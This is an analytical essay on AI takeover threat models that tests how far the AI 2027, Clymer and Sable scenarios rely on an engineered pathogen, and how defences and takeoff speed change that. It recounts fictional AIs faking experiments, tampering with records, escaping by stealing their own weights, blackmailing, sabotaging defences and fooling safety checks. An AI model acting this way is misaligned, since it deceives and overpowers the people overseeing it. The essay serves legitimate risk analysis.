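*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies thinking about 50 times as fast as people. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty. Its goals are to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Safety staff find signs of these goals, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it.

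The scenario splits into two endings at that vote. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. This solves Agent-4's successor problem, so it has no need to attack early. Agent-5 spends the following months winning officials' trust. In December 2027 it could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it goes on giving them excellent advice. The scenario describes this as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

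During 2028 the American military gives Agent-5 a growing role, and China's leading AI persuades Beijing to do the same. By the end of the year, new industrial zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but serves the two misaligned AIs. Its factories spread until people are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases several engineered diseases, and drones kill the few survivors.

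By the time the AI releases the disease in "AI 2027", it is vastly superhuman and controls the armed robots, the governments and the media, so it uses the disease to kill people after it has won control. "AI 2027" puts the point of no return two and a half years earlier. The AIs could also have attacked much sooner, but they preferred politics because it was safer. Evaluations leaked in October 2027 already showed Agent-4 to be extraordinarily capable with biological weapons.

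The takeover is almost as likely without the disease. Extinction might be slower and less complete, because Consensus-1 would have to rely on its drones or wait until it had better weapons. Kokotajlo largely accepts this. When Buterin argued that a disease was unlikely to kill nearly everybody so cleanly, Kokotajlo replied that he could imagine "a messy war" instead, and that the authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He agreed that good defences could prevent a sudden, total victory, but wrote that to stop Consensus-1 from winning the war, a country such as France would also have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two most advanced economies.

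The race ending depends much more on the agreement between the American and Chinese AIs than on the disease. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would make deals with each other rather than with people. He argued that any one of them could betray the others to humans, whose legal institutions make their promises more credible than those of an AI planning to break the law. Lukas Finnveden answered that the AIs would probably find ways to communicate. He put the chance that people would credibly offer them a large share of all future resources below 50%, even if the offer would prevent a takeover. If Davidson is right, the ending becomes much less likely, however plausible the disease is.

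The takeover in AI 2027 also depends on officials trusting Agent-5, though the authors try not to rely on superhuman persuasion. They depict ordinary lobbying done extremely well, and say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That claim seems too strong, since few lobbyists could talk a government into handing over its army. But Agent-5 can also offer better weapons designs and advice than anybody else, and officials believe that China will get ahead if they refuse.

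The authors call the scenario their best guess, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, but they also say it is one of many possible futures and that they are "not particularly attached" to it. They too compare the AI to a much better chess player, but they gave it a concrete plan because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they simply claimed that the AI would be smart enough to find a way to win. The removal test supports their view that the disease is one detail among many.

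### Clymer's story: a disease because time is short

U3, the AI in Clymer's story, belongs to a fictional company named OpenEye. At first it does research like a top human expert working 10 times as fast. It speeds up to 100 times human speed, and eventually to about 1,000 times, before improvements become hard to find. This puts it well beyond TED AI, and Clymer calls it a superintelligence.

When U3 chooses its weapon, it already controls OpenEye's computers and falsifies the experiments that might expose it. It has let foreign spies steal copies of itself, which are running in Israel, China and Russia. It also has the equivalent of 10,000 high-end AI chips hidden around the world. But it has very little physical power, because people outnumber humanoid robots by a million to one, which means there are roughly 8,000 robots worldwide.

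U3 could wait for presidents and chief executives to give it armies and companies to run. New versions don't threaten its hidden aims, because OpenEye's researchers transfer its memories from each version to the next, and the aims go with them. But rival AIs do threaten it. They are becoming more capable and more numerous, and some are warning people about U3. It therefore decides to use an engineered disease to bring humanity down to its own level of physical power, and then to rebuild industry faster than anyone else.

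The disease helps U3 gain control by wrecking governments and economies. It also lets U3 make threats, since governments that surrender receive medicine and crops that can survive. Russia accepts the offer, while the United States and China keep fighting.

In Clymer's scenario, U3 needs more than the disease to take over. It first uses forged intelligence and a faked military order to start a war between the United States and China, so that they use up their missiles on each other. It also stocks hidden bases on every major continent with AI hardware, machinery and weapons, and staffs them with criminals and cult followers it has protected from the disease. Clymer thus addresses each condition that a takeover by pathogen must meet, but each answer adds a detail that must be true for the scenario to work.

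Only 3% of humanity survives the first months. By 2031 robots outnumber human workers and U3 could kill everyone who is left, but it keeps them alive under glass domes because it retains a little of its original morality. The story therefore describes a takeover without extinction.

Without the disease, the plot would stall because U3 would have to overcome the world's armies with a few thousand robots. Its next-best plan might be to provoke a nuclear war. In the story, U3 hopes the conflict it started will lead to one, but it doesn't. U3 could also wait. The United States and China agree not to deploy dramatically superhuman AI except for military uses, so U3 might eventually have been given the armies it wanted. That would bring the story closer to *AI 2027*, except that U3's rivals would have more time to stop it. The takeover therefore depends on the disease if it has to happen within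 the year, but much less if it can happen later.

Before any disease appears in the scenario, Clymer writes that humanity has already lost. This could be true in the long run, but U3 chooses the disease because it considers the slower routes too risky.

He says the second half was hard to write. With U3 so far ahead, he was tempted to have it win by some unexplained means, but this "superintelligence of the gaps" did not satisfy him. He was 22, had not studied biology seriously since high school, and says his guesses are probably "wildly off". He asks readers who spot a flaw to remember that U3 is much more capable than he is. This reply answers doubts about U3's planning better than doubts about the pace of its laboratory work. U3 needs only about four months for work that researchers in 2024 thought would take at least a decade, largely because it replaces experiments with simulations,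 and titotal's account of how slow accurate simulations are gives some reason to doubt that pace.

One reader objected below the story that people could not build such a weapon without realising it, that a pandemic from nowhere would turn the public against AI, and that the surviving 3% could not maintain the industry U3 needs. The last objection is the most serious. Three per cent of humanity is about 240 million people, more than the tens of millions Cotra thinks today's AI population depends on, but they are scattered and hungry, and many have the wrong skills. Clymer's hidden bases are meant to deal with this. Whether they could depends on how long the stockpiled hardware would last and how quickly U3 could start making more. Clymer gives no figures for either.

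### Sable: a disease before superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell the third story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, is built by a fictional company named Galvanic. Of the three AIs, it is the least capable at the time it uses a disease.

The makers of a video version have collected passages about its abilities in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a test run, Sable thinks for 16 hours on 200,000 chips. It thinks in vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of words, and each chip produces 100 of them a second:

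100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

If each vector counted as one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think a trillion vectors. Sable could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem, but decides not to because that would attract attention.

Even so, Sable is not a superintelligence at this stage. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable tries to improve itself but runs into the successor problem and is not clever enough to solve it by redesigning itself by hand. So it is probably at or somewhat above the level of TED AI, with exceptional ability in mathematics.

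Sable escapes by stealing its own program, and acquires 2,000 chips through some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail. It secretly replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release, with a version of its own design, which gives it access to the public. Over the following months it earns money, runs scams, influences lobbyists and sabotages rival AI companies. It also has a few advanced robots kept in a remote barn. But it has no army, and it can't reach some military AI laboratories because their computers are not connected to outside networks.

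One of those laboratories might produce a stronger AI with different goals. Sable wants to weaken human control, but it still depends on people to run the power stations and factories, so it needs a disease that lets it choose whom to save. In the resulting pandemic, treatment has to be tailored to each patient, and Sable-mini does the tailoring. The world gives all its advanced chips to that work. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, and the shortage of workers has ended resistance to automation. Robots then replace people as more people die.

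Sable and U3 both use disease to gain control, but U3 destroys the economy and has to rebuild it, while Sable keeps the economy running and makes people dependent on Sable. Sable therefore doesn't have to survive without its human workforce. But its plan requires that nobody discover, over several years, who caused the disease that everyone relies on Sable-mini to treat.

Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without losing its goals, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence. Everyone then dies, either because Sable kills them or because its industry makes the planet uninhabitable. On the book's website, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes this ending as the authors' best guess at what is physically possible. The disease had already killed many people, but it contributed to the extinction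 by giving Sable the time and computing power to become a superintelligence.

Without the disease, Sable would still have money, influence and a model in wide use, but people would keep most of the chips, and laboratories beyond Sable's reach would keep working. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sable has a 60% chance of becoming a superintelligence with the disease and a 20% chance without it, and that a misaligned superintelligence then takes over 90% of the time. Without the disease, Sable's chance of taking over would fall from 54% to 18%, so the disease is a load-bearing step.

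The book's main claim, however, is that everyone dies if anyone, not only Sable's developer, builds a superintelligence by current methods. Suppose that whenever Sable fails to take over, another company builds a misaligned superintelligence half the time. The chance of a takeover by one AI or the other is then 72% with the disease and 54% without it. This 18-point reduction is half the reduction in Sable's own chance, because a rival that beats Sable may be just as dangerous to people.

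The authors present the story as an illustration. *Resources for Part II*, also on the website, states that the scenario "isn't a prediction". *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that the authors chose an early date mainly because it was easier to write about, and that Sable follows one arbitrary route among many. They write that the arguments in Part I "are what ultimately carry the case". Part I includes a chapter titled "We'd Lose". Its web page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the general questions it answers, such as how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone.

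*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes a faster version of the story, in which Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible and the plot could have jumped almost from the opening to superintelligence. The authors chose a slower path because it would seem more plausible to readers. The faster version contains no disease, but its AI is also far more capable, so it supports their claim about superintelligence without showing that Sable, as they describe it, could have taken over without a disease.

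Not all of their critics accept the general argument either. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### The three scenarios compared

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability when it uses the disease | Vastly superhuman | Well beyond top experts, especially in speed | At or somewhat above top experts; not a superintelligence |
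| What it already controls | Robot armies, governments, media | OpenEye's computers, hidden chips, very few robots | Money, influence, a widely used model |
| Job of the disease | Killing people after control is won | Gaining control, making threats | Gaining control by making people dependent |
| Takeover without it | Almost as likely | Much less likely soon; uncertain later | Less likely for Sable; a rival might still win |
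| Human extinction in the story | Yes, by disease and drones | No | Yes, but by other means, after superintelligence |
| Authors on the story's status | Best guess, one of many futures | "Not a prediction" | An illustration; the general arguments carry the case |

The disease seems at least as important to U3 as to Sable, even though U3 is the stronger AI, because U3 must act within months and has hardly any robots, while Sable has years to gather influence. What an AI controls and how long it can safely wait can therefore matter as much as how capable it is.

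### Refuting the argument by refuting one story

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, contains two arguments that people could easily misuse to conclude, from a flaw in the disease or another part of the plot, that AI will not take over. One is that language models add nothing meaningful to ordinary sources of information about biological weapons, and cannot supply the practical expertise needed to make one. The other is that AI will become superintelligent before it can run without human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop running and some people would survive.

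The argument about expertise concerns people who use AI. If it also applied to an AI acting for itself, and no such AI could make a disease, Clymer's plot would fail and Sable would lose its main plan, but Consensus-1 would already have won. The argument about infrastructure is broader because it applies to any plan that kills the workforce, whatever the weapon. It is a strong objection to Clymer's story. It is weaker against Sable, which keeps enough people alive to run its machines, and weak against Consensus-1, which has a robot economy before it kills anybody.

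Still, if U3's disease wouldn't work, and nobody can describe another plan for an AI with so little time and so few robots, we should consider an early takeover noticeably less likely. That is no reason to dismiss a takeover like Agent-5's, in which the AI gains control by being useful for years.

In all three stories, the developers' safety checks fail before the disease appears. Agent-4 gets caught, but the committee keeps using it. U3 controls the results of the experiments meant to reveal its motives, and Sable develops a way of thinking that Galvanic's alarms cannot recognise. Good evidence that developers would detect an AI like these and switch it off would therefore weaken all three stories, and with them the general argument.

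### Defending a near-human story with superhuman abilities

Defenders of a story can make the opposite mistake. When a critic objects to something a fairly weak AI does, they answer by citing abilities the AI does not have yet.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close to applying this test on its website. The page *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* considers a world with secure computer networks and strict controls on biological laboratories. It argues that these would not change the story in the long run, because a superintelligence would find another way, such as starting a religion, buying robots to build its own secret laboratory, or doing something that nobody can anticipate. But Sable is not a superintelligence when it uses the disease, so it cannot rely on methods that nobody can anticipate. And a secret laboratory is only another way to get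 a disease, which would not help in a world where engineered diseases did not work.

The phrase "in the long run" makes the answer partly defensible. Blocking the disease might only have delayed the outcome if Sable survived long enough to become a superintelligence, or if a misaligned rival became one. But a defender would have to argue that one of them probably would, and in the book the disease is one of the main things that helps Sable get that far.

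The mistake becomes more tempting when a story's AI is more like today's systems. AI in Context's version of Sable reasons in ordinary language and runs as many separate copies rather than one enormous mind. AI in Context wanted to show that a risky situation need not involve major breakthroughs in how AI is built. That may well be true, but Sable's similarity to today's systems makes any appeal to unforeseeable methods less convincing.

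A better defence of the Sable scenario would rely on what Sable already has at that point in the story: money, human helpers, a few robots and a model that talks to people all over the world. Sable got all of these without being superintelligent. The defender would then need to estimate how likely these resources are to give Sable lasting control before a laboratory beyond its reach builds something stronger.

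## Slow takeoff and the state of human defences

Sable's money and human helpers might be enough to win in one world and useless in another, depending on how well people could protect themselves and whether anyone else had an AI nearly as good. Better defences raise the takeover threshold, and so does a rival AI that is close behind the leader and on the side of people. Takeoff speed affects both, because it determines how long people have to build defences and how much advantage a lead of a few months gives.

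### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous economic and destructive power while everybody else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet even in the ending where everyone dies, *AI 2027* includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a world with medicine that good would be much harder to infect than today's. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

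He leaves aside whether superhuman AI will arrive that soon and whether it would be dangerous by default. He expects it after 2027 and says his case gets stronger the longer it takes. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defences.

Buterin's defences against airborne disease are cleaner indoor air, constant testing, and ways of strengthening the immune system, all of which are already under development. People would learn from the tests within hours that they were infected, and the tests would also detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, so a disease could not spread unnoticed. He thinks people could go much further with the technology of the scenario's 2030, perhaps to a wearable device that makes and delivers treatments on the spot.

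### How far the defences would cut transmission

A disease's basic reproduction number is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if defences push the number below 1. Buterin's rough guess is that better air would cut airborne transmission by a factor of 4, immediate knowledge of infection by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5:

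4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin puts the combined effect at perhaps a 10- to 20-fold reduction, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, "even measles". Textbook figures for the number of new cases each measles case produces run from 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.67 and 1. If the starting figure were 18, each case would still produce one new case, and the outbreak would neither grow nor die out. A tenfold cut, the bottom of Buterin's range, would leave measles at between 1.2 and 1.8, so it would keep spreading.

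The textbook range of 12 to 18 is itself doubtful. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (Fu, Sbarra and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of measles transmission to 172 immunity surveys from 57 countries. Only 22 of the central estimates fell within that range, while 129 were lower and 21 were higher, including one of 147. An 18-fold cut would therefore stop measles comfortably in most of these places and fail in about an eighth of them. Some of the variation may come from the surveys, not the disease, since those that covered only children gave a median of about 13 and those that included adults gave about 5.

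Buterin's multiplication also assumes that each defence reaches everybody. Suppose instead that each one reaches 80% of the occasions on which the disease could spread, independently of the others. The fraction of transmission that remains is then

(0.2 + 0.8/4) × (0.2 + 0.8/3) × (0.2 + 0.8/1.5) ≈ 0.137

which is a cut of about 7 times instead of 18. Measles would be at between 1.6 and 2.5. Any disease with a reproduction number below about 7 would still die out.

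Defences that do not stop a disease can still slow it a great deal. If 100 people catch a disease with a reproduction number of 18, and each round of infection takes two weeks, a million people are catching it per round after about six weeks. If defences cut the reproduction number to 1.8, the same growth takes about seven months, which gives people time to isolate themselves and develop treatments.

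The lamps and filters already exist. Rethink Priorities' *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* judged that far-UVC, ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears to be safe for people in the room, might be the most effective single measure but was too expensive to use on a large scale. More recently, the forum post *Contra Binder on Far-UVC and Filtration* estimated that one such lamp costs about $53 over five years for each hourly change of a room's air, the same as the cheapest filter. Price may therefore soon stop being the main obstacle. But the best filters are so loud at full power that people struggle to talk near them, and somebody still has to install the equipment in most of the world's buildings.

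The calculation covers only airborne disease. Buterin says his biological arguments do not address mirror life or the tiny armed drones in the scenario. He thinks neither could give the AI a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see how people would defend against them.

### Deterrence by partial defence

Buterin expects that a biological war against a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and he does not claim that they would win it. He sets a lower bar for them, a high probability that the attack would at least partly fail. He thinks that would strongly discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position in the world from attacking at all.

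Shulman's rule for when a rational AI attacks shows where this works. Rearranged, the rule says that the AI attacks only if its chance of success is above

(U(cooperation) − U(failure)) / (U(success) − U(failure))

An AI with a good deal of influence might value success at 1, failure at 0 and its present position at 0.9. It would then attack only if its chance of success were above 90%, so a defence that cut that chance from 95% to 85% would deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed. An AI that expects its company to replace it might value cooperation at only 0.05. It would still attack at 85%, and defences would have to push its chance below 5% to deter it. Partial defences therefore work best against an AI that already has a lot to lose and worst against a near-human AI with little time, which is the kind most likely to need a pathogen.

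To be deterred, the AI must also stand to lose a lot from a failed attack. If its robots already control most of the world and the survivors can do it little harm, it might value a failed attack at 0.85, and it would then attack given only a one-in-three chance of success. Kokotajlo replies that the result might be a messy war that Consensus-1 would still win, which amounts to saying that the AI would lose little by failing. The survivors' ability to strike back may therefore matter more than their number.

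Deterrence may also only postpone the attack, as when Agent-5 passes up a coup in *AI 2027*. The delay is valuable if people use it to find out what the AI wants, but much less so if they give the AI more power in the meantime.

### Three conditions and one objection

Buterin says that defences on this scale would work only under three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
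- Consensus-1 cannot hack everybody's defences and switch them off at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks local control could go either way, depending on choices that governments make in the next few years. He acknowledges that he is more hopeful about defence against hacking than most experts in the field. He is hopeful because software companies could run the best bug-finding AIs on their own code before releasing it, which in the long run would leave few flaws for an attacker. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies could not produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be less powerful than it is in the scenario.

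To defend against persuasion, he proposes giving people personal AIs that run on their own devices and warn them when something is trying to manipulate them. He concedes that getting everyone to adopt these in so short a time would be very hard, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

Kokotajlo's main objection is that these defences need a trustworthy AI nearly as good as the leading one. In the ending where everyone dies, nobody learns how to make such an AI. He imagines the leading companies buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that the only systems able to invent a wearable vaccine factory are the misaligned AIs and their offshoots, which would sabotage it. His co-author Eli Lifland adds that people might not have to build a loyal AI themselves if they could test whether an AI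 was loyal. The misaligned AIs would then have to hide any such test from them. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but an AI only somewhat above human level might struggle.

Tom Davidson, who has modelled the speed of takeoff, doubts that sabotage would be so easy to hide. The AI company could ask its AI for the 50 best ideas for defence, and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo answers that the AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. He compares this with OpenAI, which he says could be working much harder on rules to stop a few people gaining too much power through AI, yet not everyone is convinced that it is acting in bad faith.

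Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thinks the comparison understates how much power a company has over its own AI. If the whole company wanted defences, he expects the effect on the AI would be substantial. Kokotajlo accepts this, but says he was imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who did not. So the two sides disagree less about technology than about whether the leaders would already be suspicious. A slow takeoff should strengthen Davidson's argument, because it gives people years of experience with AIs that are still fairly bad at hiding sabotage.

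### Would people build them in time?

Yudkowsky doubts that defences will arrive on time, even when they are possible. He had not read Buterin's essay, and was responding to the general hope that steady progress in AI will keep defence ahead of attack. He asked why nobody had built, in advance, an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by other AIs. He also noted that even after Covid, governments did not shut down research that makes germs more dangerous or invest massively in protection.

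One commenter, in a separate discussion of biological risk, argued that the United States is worse prepared for a pandemic than it was before Covid, because trust in its health authorities has collapsed and their budgets have been cut. But Buterin pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that researchers produced powerful Covid vaccines within a year, using methods that had matured only in the previous decade.

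Both examples can describe the same society, which may invent things quickly in an emergency but be slow to pay for protection before one. Such a society would be poorly prepared for an AI that attacks without warning. It would be better prepared in a slow takeoff if weaker AIs made failed attempts first and governments treated those attempts as an emergency.

### What a lead of six months is worth

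Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose to it. Davidson disagrees, because he expects the physical work of both a takeover and its prevention to take years. An AI may design a better robot in an afternoon, but building the factories to produce it would take much longer, and defenders can catch up on the design in that time.

Davidson's point applies well to robot armies but less well to disease. Biological weapons, as Shulman observed, need far less physical infrastructure than other weapons of mass destruction, while defenders would have to install filters and lamps in millions of buildings. Slow construction would therefore hold back defenders more than the attacker. If factories and robots took years to spread, disease would be one of the few routes to takeover that did not have to wait for them, at least until the AI needed machines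 to replace its human workforce.

The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. In the interview, Buterin explains that the ratios between AIs stay the same if they all grow exponentially, but that a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. In his worst case, somebody makes a sudden discovery, uses it to make all the other discoveries before anyone else, and takes over everything.

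The size of the ratio matters too. If capability, measured somehow as a single number, doubles every d months and the rival is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the lead L is six months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable when the doubling time d is a year, 4 times when it is three months, and 64 times when it is one month. Two people who disagree about whether a six-month lead is decisive may therefore be disagreeing about d. A slow takeoff makes the same lead less dangerous, although it may give the leader more time to extend the lead.

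The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* treats the speed of progress and the number of leading developers as separate variables in its scenarios, and Carlsmith also separates them. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if the leading developers were close rivals, particularly if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making one would set a company back more than three months.

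Davidson argues that if defenders can still succeed while six months behind, a single company that solves the problem of making AI trustworthy could protect everyone, even if its competitors failed. That would be a reason not to merge all the companies into one national project. Buterin likewise fears that building one dominant AI and trusting it to be good would leave people with no way to resist it if it weren't.

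Finnveden objects to this reasoning because he expects several superintelligences, if all were misaligned, to cooperate against humanity and share the proceeds. He thinks governments might well want to use different AIs in different parts of the army, but this would not help if all the AIs joined the same plot. Davidson had suggested that people could buy off one of the plotters, and he adds that they would not have to offer a large share of the future to an AI that cared little about resources beyond a certain amount. A few people might be able to make the offer without the agreement of all humanity. Finnveden accepts this for AIs that are easily satisfied, but not for ones that always want more.

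*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a story about closer competition than in the group's earlier *AI 2027*. Two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, while China is more than six months behind. OpenBrain's misaligned Agent-4 expects the company to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which merges with China's leading AI, also misaligned. In the US, a rival company's model helps to test Agent-4 and reports that it is dangerous. The results look ambiguous to human scientists because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the president orders a shutdown anyway. By then copies are running in China, and they soon spread elsewhere.

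In the story, one of the two rivals with access to Agent-4 helps expose it and the other helps it escape. This shows why the number of rivals is a poor measure of safety, though the story is not evidence about what would happen. AI Futures Project writes that the course of events depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year it starts.

### The danger of a long middle period

A slow takeoff also prolongs the period in which AI speeds up science but cannot yet protect anybody. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, a 2026 essay mainly about people who might misuse the results, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a disease that would kill everyone, but that somebody may be able to by 2036 if AI compresses a century of progress into ten years. The essay argues that this could happen even if every AI refuses to help with weapons, because general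 biology would have advanced and there seems to be no way to advance it while leaving out only the dangerous parts.

On this view, a fast takeoff carries less risk from disease, because little time passes between AI that accelerates biology and AI that can shut down the danger. But that also leaves people little time to make the AI trustworthy. The author concludes that biological risk from AI is lowest when the risk of AI takeover is highest, and that people who hope for a slow takeoff should expect the biological danger to rise before it falls.

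One reader objected that the essay assumes AI speeds up research in biology but not the systems for managing it. The reader gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. With even a short lead, defenders can use such a model to repair the flaws before attackers have anything similar. Another reader agreed about computers but thought nobody knows whether defence wins in biology, where it would have to protect much of the living world and not only people. Buterin's filters and tests are a partial answer, but they cannot be distributed like a software update.

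Another objection was that some governments have probably been able to create a world-ending disease for decades, and have not done so because no government wants the world to end. If this is right, the main thing missing is a motive, and AI-aided science adds less new danger than the essay suggests. The objection is less reassuring about takeover, because a misaligned AI would be a new actor with a motive. Like a government, though, it would still have to survive the consequences.

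Another commenter thought the essay offers too simple a choice between speeding up AI and not doing so. Developers could train AI specifically for defensive work, and governments could use it to watch for early signs of an attack. The commenter thought this might provide a lot more time, but did not claim the time would be unlimited.

The amount of time a slow takeoff would provide is uncertain too. Some years ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. People called this a slow takeoff at the time. Four years is long enough to develop a vaccine and improve a lot of software, but probably not to refit most of the world's buildings without an emergency effort.

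### What takeoff speed does to the pathogen's role

The table below combines the length of the near-human period with the state of defences. All the numbers are invented. During the near-human period, the chance of takeover by pathogen starts at 1% a year, and the chance by any other route is 0.5% a year. Afterwards the world faces a vastly superhuman AI, which takes over in 20% of cases after a fast takeoff and 10% after a slow one. The second figure is lower because it assumes people used the extra time to make the AI safer.

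| | Fast takeoff | Slow, pathogen risk constant | Slow, defences improve | Slow, danger grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-human period | 3 months | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Yearly pathogen risk | 1% | 1% | Halves each year | Grows by half each year |
| Total takeover risk | 20.3% | 16.5% | 13.9% | 23.3% |
| Total without the pathogen | 20.1% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

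In the fast case the pathogen hardly matters, because almost all of the risk comes from an AI with many other ways to take over. It matters much more in each slow case, and even when defences improve quickly, removing it lowers the risk by about eight times as many percentage points as in the fast case. The result also holds without the assumption that a slow takeoff makes the later AI safer. If the later risk were 20% in the second column as well, removing the pathogen would still lower the total by 3.8 percentage points.

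A slow takeoff therefore tends to make the takeover argument depend more on the pathogen, even where it makes takeover less likely overall. The exception is a slow takeoff in which people build good defences before any AI can attempt the pathogen route. Because those defences already block the route, it adds little risk, and the remaining risk comes from politics, hacking and robots.

Those other routes also become easier as people rely more on AI and build more robots, so the 0.5% in the model should rise. The pathogen's share of the yearly risk would then be highest in the first years of a slow takeoff, when few robots exist and officials are still wary of AI advice. The fewest buildings would have filters in those years too.

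## How much takeover risk biosecurity could remove

Filters, masks and disease surveillance would be worth buying even if no AI ever turned against people, but they are worth more if they also make an AI takeover less likely. The most explicit attempt to estimate that reduction in risk is a forum post, *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*. Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, supposes that humanity is completely robust to biological attack from any source and asks how much this would reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. He warns that his numbers are rough and that further debate would probably change them substantially.

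### Larsen's estimate

The main objection Larsen considers is that closing any single route to takeover doesn't matter much, because AIs that want to take over can improve themselves until they find the next easiest route. He finds this persuasive but not completely so, because the successor problem may keep misaligned AIs from improving themselves freely. Closing a route also raises the takeover threshold, which gives people time to make AI safer, or to notice that something is wrong and slow down.

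He considers the point at which AIs become more useful than people for making AI progress, so that removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people. Among AIs that are misaligned at that point, he guesses that three outcomes have relative likelihoods of 1:1:3:

- The AI's successors share its goals, by default or because aligning them is fairly easy (20%).
- The successors have different goals, but they and the AI agree to pursue a compromise, which he calls a "values handshake" (20%).
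- The successors have different goals and there is no such agreement (60%).

He expects the 60% to shrink as AIs get smarter.

An AI without a solution has reason to attack before TED AI arrives. Larsen estimates that preventing every takeover before then would avert about a quarter of existential risk. His estimate is below 60% because an AI may also be able to plant a hidden loyalty in its successors, or keep control of them. If only AIs without a solution attack early, his figures imply that about 42% of them do so (0.25 / 0.60).

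He then divides the early attacks among five routes: a pathogen, rapid political capture of AI companies or governments, an uprising of drones or humanoid robots, nanotechnology, and other exotic or unknown methods. He finds the pathogen the most compelling by a fair amount and assigns it a third of the early attacks.

| Step | Larsen's figure |
|---|---|
| Share of risk from takeovers before TED AI | 1/4 |
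| Share of those that use a pathogen | 1/3 |
| Product | 1/12 |
| Probability of AI takeover | about 70% |
| Risk from early takeovers by pathogen | about 6% |
| Added for later AIs that use a pathogen | about 2 points |
| Total | about 8% |

The result depends heavily on the 70% chance of takeover, which many people who worry about takeover would put far lower. The proportion is easier to apply to other estimates. On Larsen's figures, about 11% of takeover risk passes through a pathogen (8/70), so someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10% would put the chance of takeover through a pathogen at just over 1%.

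The 8% leaves out biological attacks by people and by weaker AIs during the chaos of takeoff. A commenter in the thread guesses that these add about 1% and 2%, respectively. Complete protection would remove these risks too.

### Risk through a route and risk removed

Larsen asks how much risk would disappear, but his final figure is for the existential risk that "flows through" biological catastrophe. These amounts are equal only if an AI that could not use a pathogen would never succeed by another route. One reply to his post makes this objection. Closing a route that carries half the risk normally lowers the total by less than half, because even an AI that cannot improve itself can try its second-best plan.

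Let F be the risk that passes through the pathogen route, and r the fallback's chance of success as a fraction of the pathogen's. Then

risk removed = F × (1 − r)

If the fallback is half as likely to succeed, r is 0.5 and the gain falls from 8% to 4%. If it is 90% as likely, r is 0.9 and the gain falls to 0.8%.

Stronger AIs have better fallbacks, so r is higher for them. Suppose that AIs below the TED level contribute 6 percentage points of takeover risk through the pathogen route, with an r of 0.5, and later AIs contribute 2 points, with an r of 0.95. Biosecurity then removes 3 points from the earlier AIs' risk and 0.1 from the later AIs' risk, or 3.1 points in all. The later AIs account for a quarter of the risk through the route but only about 3% of the risk removed.

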